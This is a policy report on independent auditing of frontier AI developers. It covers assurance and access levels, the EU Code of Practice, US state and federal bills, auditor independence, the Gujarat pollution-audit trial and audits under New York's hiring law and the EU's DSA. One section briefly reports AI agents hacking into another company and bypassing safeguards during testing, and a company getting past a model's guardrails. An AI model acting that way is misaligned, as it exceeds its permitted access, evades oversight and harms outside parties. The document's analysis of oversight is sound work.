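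| AAL-3, high | Watches the company for years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Adds tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has a wholly new way of cheating or an unknown flaw in the cryptography | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

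At AAL-1, an auditor of the company with the biology exam would run separate biology tests and accept the company's word on most other things. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat the exam to confirm the 85%, check that the released model was the one that took it, and ask staff how the company really decided to release it. At AAL-3, the auditor could look for a second, more dangerous model the company had never mentioned. An AAL-4 audit should expose such a model even if the company had falsified its records.

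Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count the testing organisation METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits.

Both recommended levels can catch carelessness, and AAL-2 can also catch a company that selectively reports favourable test results, but neither is designed to catch a determined liar. AAL-2 may be enough for someone who mainly fears that companies will cut corners under commercial pressure, while someone who fears deliberate concealment needs at least AAL-3. In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Several of them work for organisations that test or certify AI and could gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason for some caution about their recommendations, but if anything it makes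 their doubts about the upper levels more credible.

The Illinois Act doesn't require auditors to state an assurance level, but an expert reader could probably infer it from the audit report's methods section. The cost estimates also seem odd given the Act's penalties, because an AAL-2 audit might cost as much as the maximum fine for a first violation.

### Three levels of access to a model

Charnock and colleagues' *access levels* have a confusingly similar name but are narrower in scope. They cover what an evaluator can do with one model, what the developer explains about it, and how long the evaluation may take.

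| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, chains of thought and the option to turn filters off | Standing instructions to the model, sensitive topics in its training data, design of its safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
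| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds how the developer ran its own tests, and the settings and tools used in the product | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Adds activations and full white-box access | Adds full test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

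The first three assurance levels call for roughly the same depth of access to the model as AL1, AL2 and AL3, but deep access doesn't guarantee a high assurance level. An evaluator with AL3 access might spend two months examining one model, learn nothing about the company's other models or its management, and produce only an AAL-1 audit. Deep access also can't make up for a lack of time. An evaluator who gets a thousand pages of test reports and a week to use them will not read most of the pages.

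Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly feasible for companies. Deciding which model needs which level is harder, because the suggested uses depend on how dangerous the model is, which is what the evaluator is there to find out. Quick preliminary tests could help, but they are the tests most likely to miss a hidden ability. It would be safer to start with AL2 for any model that might be a large advance and reduce access for later, minor versions.

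### What Europe asks for

The EU has gone further than the American states in specifying external evaluation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a Code of Practice for companies whose models pose systemic risk under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is voluntary and that a company may show it complies with the Act in some other way. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission is due to begin enforcing them a year later.

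Under Appendix 3.5, a company that signs the Code commits to having qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, in addition to its own tests. The risks to be assessed always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Appendix 3.4 sets the evaluators' working conditions. They should have adequate access, which may include activations, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with relevant training data and past test results. They should also have enough computing power and staff. For most risks and methods, the Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without their permission, which makes it harder to train the next model to pass them.

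The first of two exemptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. The company must foresee no materially different route to harm, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless increases), and the company must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. This saves evaluators from repeating their work for every small update. But any model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference if the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable, so a company could skip outside testing of a new model by comparing it with an older one that no outsider ever tested.

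The second exemption applies if the company searches early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company using either exemption must justify doing so to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. If neither exemption applies, the company must tell the AI Office what access its evaluators had and supply any reports they wrote, within the limits of confidentiality.

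The Code also covers testing after release. Unless the first exemption applies, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released model versions, those versions' chains of thought, and their least restricted counterparts. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

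The weak point is the word "adequate". Charnock and colleagues read the Code as accepting best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they match these three standards to their three access levels. Best practice here means roughly what model providers accept as the best techniques. If providers have all been giving evaluators very little access, a standard based on what they do will be low. The Code separately requires state-of-the-art testing, which the AI Office could use to insist on more access.

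### What evaluators have had in practice

Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had only about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models released in 2025, or about a quarter of the period in the Code. This doesn't prove a breach, because the Code gives 20 days as an example of suitable time rather than a fixed minimum, and Sonnet 4 came out before the rules applied. But in one to three weeks, evaluators can mostly just run tests they already have and find the obvious problems. They usually can't design new tests or repeat tests that went wrong.

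According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators in December 2025 had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few had early or privileged access. Companies often chose the timing and scope of the work and influenced what the evaluators published. Government bodies had more access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, several versions of their safeguards and details of how these worked. Private evaluators sometimes had to rely on assurances. For example, OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which helped somewhat but still required METR to trust the company it was evaluating.

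The situation had changed little by May 2026, when *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) described developers restricting access because of security concerns and evaluators lacking the information they need. The report, for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project.

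### Auditors as a route for leaks

Those security concerns are reasonable, because every auditor with deep access adds people, accounts and computers that a thief could target. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, tampering, stolen passwords and access that continues after the job ends. Even if an evaluator is honest, someone who obtained enough word probabilities from its data could work out parts of the model's design. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version of the model to plan a cyberattack. An auditor who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

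A leaked interview or organisation chart might embarrass a company, while leaked weights would let the thief run the model without its safeguards. The risk of leaks is therefore a strong objection to giving auditors a copy of the weights, but a fairly weak one to sharing most of the evidence in a compliance audit.

Auditors seldom need their own copy of the weights. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while the auditor sends instructions and gets back selected results, including some grey-box and white-box measurements. For documents, companies can borrow two practices from mergers, where the two sides often need to study each other's secrets before agreeing to a deal. *Clean rooms* are isolated spaces for reading confidential material, and *clean teams* are groups whose members see the material but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict. An audit firm could also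 split the work into tiers, so that two people examine the model's internals on site, others read governance records, and only the lead auditor sees all the conclusions. Accounts that expire automatically prevent access from outlasting the job, and logs of each auditor's actions make misuse easier to trace.

Technology may eventually reduce the need for auditors and developers to trust each other. The non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried *secure enclaves*, sealed areas of a chip where an evaluator can test a developer's model without either party seeing the other's secrets. So far they have done this only with small systems that are not in commercial use.

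These precautions can weaken the audit if the developer controls them. When the auditor works on the developer's premises, staff may be able to watch which tests are run and prepare the next model for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments that keep the developer from observing or influencing the work, and want auditors to document it well enough for someone else to repeat it. That will be hard in Illinois, where an auditor may have to leave the building with few notes. A sensible compromise would be to keep the full notes on site in a sealed archive that a second auditor could open.

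### Why findings expire

Even a secure and thorough audit describes the company and its models only at one point in time. Developers change their models often, and they can change a product's behaviour without altering the weights, by connecting a new tool, loosening a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

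Suppose the company with the biology exam connects its model to a database of laboratory methods, and the score rises from 85% to 93%, above the company's own limit of 90%. An audit report that approved the model last month is still on the website. The report is still accurate about the system the auditor examined, but that system did not include the database.

Brundage and colleagues suggest attaching conditions to each finding, such as the model version, filters and tools in use. If the company materially changes any of these, the finding is suspended or downgraded until an auditor reviews it again. Management and safety culture change slowly, so a review once or twice a year may be enough. A new model or a serious incident should trigger a separate review, and automated monitoring would have to cover settings that can change daily.

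The laws and bills follow this idea to different degrees. Illinois's annual audit suits the parts of a company that change slowly but could miss several generations of models. The FRONTIER Act's seven-day rule for findings that no longer hold comes closer to the idea. Under the EU Code, a company that deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its safety case must finish a new assessment before it releases the change. Companies must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

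All of this depends on deciding which changes are material, and there is no agreed test for that. Small changes can also add up. If each of six updates raises the biology score by one point, the company can call each one minor and still end up at 91%. Comparing each update with the version the auditor examined, rather than with the previous release, would reveal the cumulative change.

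## Who the auditors are, who pays them, and whether there are enough

If an auditor decides that six small updates add up to a material change, that finding is expensive for the developer. In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year.

### What independence consists of

An auditor can be independent in some ways and not in others. The auditor may own shares in the developer, or the developer may own shares in the auditor. The developer may pay the fee, and may pay more for a favorable result. Whoever chooses the auditor can usually dismiss it too. Staff may move between the auditor and the developer, or hope to. If the developer controls publication, an honest report may never reach anyone who can act on it.

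The Illinois General Assembly's Act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, and from making any payment depend on the audit's results. The US House text of the FRONTIER Act has nearly the same wording for its compliance audit.

Suppose that a few specialists set up an audit firm whose only income is $1 million a year from the company with the biology exam, paid whatever the audit concludes. Neither business owns any of the other. The firm would close without the contract, so in the everyday sense it has a large financial interest in its client. But the Illinois Act doesn't define "financial interest," and the sentence after the one that uses the term allows developers to pay their auditors. A court would probably read the term as something like ownership, in which case the firm would qualify as an auditor.

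The rule against payment by results doesn't help much here, because it covers the fee for this year's audit and the firm is worried about losing next year's. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing a $1 million contract from 10% to 60%, issuing it would cost the firm $500,000 in expected income, and the developer would never have to explain why it changed auditors. A large accounting firm could easily absorb the loss of one client, though the partner who runs that account might not. Legislators could cap the share of an auditor's income that comes from one developer, but there are so few frontier developers that a specialist firm would struggle to stay under a low cap.

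### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factory audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a randomised trial they ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India.

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants there to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant,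 so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them in the usual system and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- They had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning. The study calls these visits *backchecks*.
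- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, so that the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In the usual system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just under that limit. The reform cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully about plants assigned to it than about plants that had hired it, so better auditors alone can't explain the result.

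About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group were also polluting less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Part of the effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits.

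The trial can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when they began paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still take a bribe. And if plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business. More frequent inspection did not appear to be a substitute. In the preliminary analysis in a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), doubling government inspections from two to four a year did not significantly reduce pollution.

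### From chimneys to AI models

The same incentive applies to AI auditors. Gujarat's auditors filed false reports despite certification, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing their licences. The Illinois audit clause has none of those safeguards, and its ban on shareholdings is unlikely to prevent false reports when they did not.

An AI auditor has more to lose from a scandal than a small firm selling $300 pollution reports. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may work better in markets with few firms, but add that, judging by recent American experience, it does not keep reports reliable without a regulator. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, makes the case for reputation in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. The collapse presumably frightened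 other auditors, but it came too late to protect anyone who had relied on Enron's accounts.

Backchecks can work for compliance audits but are harder to apply to adequacy assessments. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same gas, and a second auditor can repeat the biology exam or confirm that the head of safety signed the form before the launch. But if one assessor thinks 90% is a sensible danger threshold and another thinks it is far too high, a second assessment won't settle the disagreement, and a bonus for "accuracy" would reward assessors for agreeing with the checker.

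Random assignment is also harder with a handful of developers than with hundreds of similar factories. An AI auditor may need months to learn how a company works, so replacing the auditor every year would waste much of that effort. For cases like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments. A three-year appointment that the developer could neither cancel nor renew would keep much of the benefit of random assignment.

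Audits also depend on penalties for their effect. The plants that reduced their pollution were those with the most to fear from the Gujarat regulator, which threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in more than 70% of cases where readings exceeded ten times the limit. Illinois's fines are small for a large developer, so a truthful audit there would have to influence the developer mainly through bad publicity.

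### Who could choose and pay instead

Illinois chose to have developers pick and pay their own auditors, which requires no new agency. Credit-rating agencies work in much the same way. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

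The FRONTIER Act would still let developers choose their auditors, but the largest developers would have to use a licensed IVO for the adequacy assessment. The compliance auditor would not need a licence. The independence requirements for IVOs would depend heavily on licensing rules, which the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would report annually on the IVO market and on how independent IVOs are from the industry.

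Under a *pooled levy*, every developer pays into a common fund, and a separate body spends it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something close to this in July 2026, modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. No single developer could punish an examiner by withholding a fee, though the industry could still press for a lenient regulator. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) therefore proposes that industry money pay for shared testing tools but not fund whoever defines "safe". It also proposes tying multi-year funding to model access in one agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

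A government agency could also assign the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and pay them from such a levy. This is the most direct way to remove the reward for leniency. But officials could misuse this power by sending a hostile auditor to a company that had annoyed them. Choosing auditors at random from a list of qualified firms would prevent that, provided the list included enough firms without conflicts of interest.

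Insurers have a reason to want honest audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but their losses stop at the limit of the policy. If a developer has $1 billion of cover and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, the insurer would bear one ten-thousandth of the damage. Insurers could therefore pay for good audits of the risk of ordinary accidents and still leave the catastrophes these laws cover largely unexamined.

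A more modest reform is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put the auditors of American public companies under a non-profit oversight body that decides who may perform audits, investigates auditors and fines them. Congress left companies to hire and pay their own auditors. It did not require them to change audit firms periodically, though three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had argued for this. The Act also restricted the other services an auditor may sell to a client, because a firm that hopes to win a large consulting contract has a reason to go easy on the client.

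Illinois has no such supervisor and no explicit rule on consulting. Adding an agency with the power to repeat a sample of audits would be fairly cheap, and it would adopt the part of the Gujarat reform that best suits compliance audits.

### Whether there are enough auditors

Several kinds of organisation could audit frontier developers. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Transluce, both non-profits, know how to test frontier models, but searching a company's records is a different skill. AVERI, an institute founded by Miles Brundage, *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, works on how such audits should be done. Accounting firms have the staff and long experience checking whether managers follow procedures, but they need outside help with the models. Government institutes in Britain and the United States don't depend on developers' fees, though so far they have tested models rather than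 audited companies.

The laws make it easy for accounting firms to enter the market. Illinois requires an auditor to have experience "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in frontier safety, so a firm can bring in expertise it lacks. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract specialised parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. However, subcontracting does not increase the number of specialists. If three accounting firms all hired the same small laboratory, the market would look competitive, but all three would depend on that laboratory's technical opinion.

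A shortage of qualified people is probably a bigger constraint than money. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that the cost of a moderate-assurance audit starts at about 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the Illinois threshold. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a role that the audit team lacks.

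Suppose ten developers each need a team of 12 auditors for four months (these figures are invented). That is 480 person-months, or 40 people working all year. If every developer wanted its audit to start in January 2028, they would need 120 people at once. Neither number is large by the standards of accountancy, but most people with the right experience work for the developers or recently did. A strict ban on auditing a former employer would make the auditors more independent but leave fewer of them.

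Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a career, with scholarships in exchange for service and conflict-of-interest rules that stop people from using it to get a job at a developer. That would take years. In the meantime, a waiting period before auditors may join a client seems better than a long ban on developers' former employees becoming auditors, because it protects the audit without excluding the people who know most.

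### Accreditation in California and New York

California has begun to regulate auditors before requiring any audits. The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The federal bill also uses the term IVO, but designation in California is voluntary. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but may not accept payment that depends on the result. It must report each year on its methods and any funding changes relevant to its independence.

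The law gives developers one possible benefit from an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence, though it is not conclusive.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a covered audit, broadly one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405*, presented the register as preparation in case the law later required audits. Industry associations opposed it.

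Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a client within 12 months of the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. The official digest of the enacted law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), mentions neither ban. It describes a rule against seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit, and a general rule against relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair independence. An auditor could apparently seek a job with the client as soon as the audit is over.

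Two identical New York bills go further, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in May, and the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced in July. They would require large developers to have a verifier check their compliance every year. Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier without a financial stake, and after that only a state-accredited one. The verifier would also judge whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements matched the findings. Officials could inspect the full report, which they can't do in Illinois. Both bills went to committee, and they will lapse when the legislative term ends at the end of 2026 unless lawmakers pass them first.

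| | Illinois Act, and FRONTIER Act compliance audit | New York bills | California laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No financial interest either way | No financial stake either way; accreditation rules from 2029 | No interest likely to impair independence |
| Payment | Developer may pay, but not by results | Same | Same |
| Choice of auditor | Developer | Developer, from an accredited list from 2029 | Client, from a register from 2029 |
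| Staff moving to the client | No specific rule | State may impose a waiting period | No job-seeking during the audit |
| Publication | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | Verifier publishes a summary | Auditor gives the client a report |

Virginia has ordered a study of whether to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition. Audits in Illinois begin in January 2028, so the first auditors there may start work before any state has accredited one.

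### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have offered to go beyond these laws. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to confirm the slowdown. Krywko reports that the evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then made a similar commitment.

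Evaluators who worked at the company every day could have conversations with staff that documents can't replace. But Chiodo expects they would get a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who had become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls this a recipe for "cultural capture". The objection applies to any long engagement, including the years of monitoring that high assurance requires. An audit body could reduce the problem by rotating individuals through the company while keeping its own records and a permanent team elsewhere.

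Anthropic would keep the right to redact material that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive. Amodei ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but a damaging finding about safeguards will often be security-sensitive too. Chiodo thinks that keeping this right defeats the purpose. A narrower remedy would be to let someone other than the company decide disputed redactions.

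Within days of the pledges, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had told one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors it could support the IVO requirement, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA*. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a specific federal mandate for outside evaluators. OpenAI also said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind to create an oversight body. A company can withdraw a voluntary invitation when an evaluator becomes inconvenient, but under the bill a very large developer would face daily fines for doing the same to its IVO.

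## The argument for making audits compulsory, and the objections

Fines of up to $1 million a day need a justification. The case for compulsory audits by private bodies rests on five claims:

1. People outside the frontier developers bear much of the risk from a dangerous model, and they can't check what the developers say about it.
2. Voluntary audits don't solve this, because the developer chooses when they happen, what they cover and what the public learns.
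3. Independent audits find things that matter.
4. What they find is worth the cost, the delay and the danger of false reassurance.
5. Private auditors do this better than government testers, and better than lawsuits alone.

Someone who accepts the first four claims and rejects the last has an argument for government testing, not for private audits.

### What outsiders can check for themselves

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic then confirmed three similar incidents with its own models. OpenAI's agents had bypassed safeguards during cybersecurity testing, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. A model can therefore harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. Nobody outside the developer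 had a right to inspect the test records to find out why the safeguards failed.

Outsiders can still find some faults without an audit, though, because many people try to break a model once it is on sale. *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, recounts that in June 2026 another company found a way past the guardrails of Anthropic's Fable 5 and told government officials. Developers also lose customers when their products go wrong. But public testing starts only after release, and it doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. The commercial incentive is limited too, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, and a pandemic could cost far more than that.

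A more awkward objection is that the hacking incidents seem to have surprised the developers. If OpenAI's staff didn't foresee what their agents would do, an auditor who read their records might not have either. This objection is stronger against an audit that only reviews compliance than against one in which an outsider examines the test set-up and checks whether the agents really can't reach the internet.

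### The voluntary federal scheme

The Trump administration accepts that the government should see the most capable models early, but thinks developers should choose whether to show them. The administration states in the opening of Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June and published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that it will not stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Under the order, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

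Under the executive order described in Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), federal agencies use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models the voluntary framework covers. The director of the National Security Agency has the final say, and the order rules out any mandatory licence.

This argument has some merit. Intelligence agencies know things about cyberattacks that private auditors don't, and a company may share more when nothing it shares can lead to a fine. The large developers have also cooperated. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

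The public learns very little from the scheme, however. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time, but wouldn't reveal what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself, though an official told Axios that this didn't oblige the administration to "broadcast" it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision baffling and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

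By September a coalition from the left and right was demanding that the White House publish its testing framework. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

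Some of that secrecy is sensible, because a developer that knew the hacking tests could train its model to do badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the confidentiality terms or the rules for choosing which partners get early access.

The framework would still have other limits if it were published. The benchmark covers hacking, so the company with the biology exam could take part without having to defend its 90% threshold. A developer can also decline to take part, or stop cooperating when the results become embarrassing. Private evaluators have also had trouble with voluntary access. For example, they got only a single week with Claude Sonnet 4.

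The new scheme may also not be voluntary in practice. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government issued an export-control directive that took Fable 5 off the market worldwide. Sexton argues that officials acted on the other company's tip, not on a systematic evaluation, and that they never explained why they later lifted the restrictions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, but the government issued no such order against it. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had warned that the scheme could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Frontier developers in the United States therefore already face a kind of compulsion, and under a statute they would at least know in advance what they had to do.

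### Hiring software in New York

Governments have already required technology firms to undergo audits, so evidence can partly answer whether compulsory audits produce useful findings. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that rely heavily on automated software to screen applicants. They must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants that they use the software.

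The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial group. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but doesn't set a minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody can say how many of the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether its software is covered. An employer is exempt if it gives the software's score no more weight than other factors, even if another employer using the same product is covered. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, because a missing report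 may mean either that the employer broke the law or that the law never applied. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said it didn't apply to them.

The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, though auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many products on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. That can be rational, because not posting an audit could cost an employer at most about $547,500 a year in fines, while posting a bad ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

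By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had still found only 116 audits (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many applicants hadn't stated their race or sex, and the missing answers could have hidden ratios below 0.8. The city kept no central collection of reports, and some employers replaced each old audit with the new one.

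Enforcement was also poor. The city agency in charge reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the staff called the city's hotline to ask about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

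Illinois should avoid the worst of this. It has a few well-known companies to monitor rather than thousands of employers, and officials will receive the redacted reports without having to search for them. OpenAI can't plausibly deny that it trains large models. But a damaging audit is a legal risk in Illinois too, and a frontier developer that can't withhold the report has another reason to keep its framework vague.

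### Large platforms in Europe

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a closer precedent, because it covers a small number of very large companies. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion on each legal obligation, as Google (2025) explains in a report on its own audit. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of search engines in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, so OpenAI will have to be audited too.

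The auditors' overall opinions have been harsher than their opinions on individual obligations, evidently because a few failures are enough for a platform to fail. In the first round, published in late 2024, every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Compact (2026), an IT magazine. In the second round, 19 services got a negative overall opinion, one got a positive and one got a positive with comments. But figures from KPMG, one of the auditors, show that only 6% of opinions on individual obligations were negative in that round, down from 11%, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%.

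That improvement could mean that platforms fixed their faults or that auditors became more lenient. Some of it may also come from newly covered platforms or from auditors declining to give an opinion.

Auditors often declined to give a conclusion. When Ernst & Young (EY) audited Facebook in the first round, it gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, because the Commission was investigating Facebook and might hold evidence that EY hadn't seen. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) finds no legal basis for this. Declining for this reason also means that the audit doesn't cover the areas where a regulator already suspects a problem. Auditors declined again in the newest round. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Deloitte excluded seven potential risks from its audit of the shopping platform Shein.

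Where auditors did give opinions, they mostly checked procedures. The DSA requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or elections. Of the DSA's duties, this is the most similar to having a frontier safety framework. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors largely confirmed that platforms had a process and that the paperwork matched it.

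The auditors often took their standards from the company they were auditing. The DSA tells platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post illegal content. Facebook defines that as at least seven infringements in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. EY's contract with Meta said EY would give no legal interpretations, so EY reported the definition without judging it. An auditor working under the same terms would give the company with the biology exam a good result.

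Auditors were weakest at assessing the algorithms. In its audit of YouTube, EY expressly gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithmic systems. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors handled the same rules at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They attribute this to methods that accountants developed for ledgers and approval forms, which change little from day to day.

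Solarova and colleagues also cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether users got an explanation would have passed TikTok. They want auditors to create simulated users and watch what the algorithm does to them.

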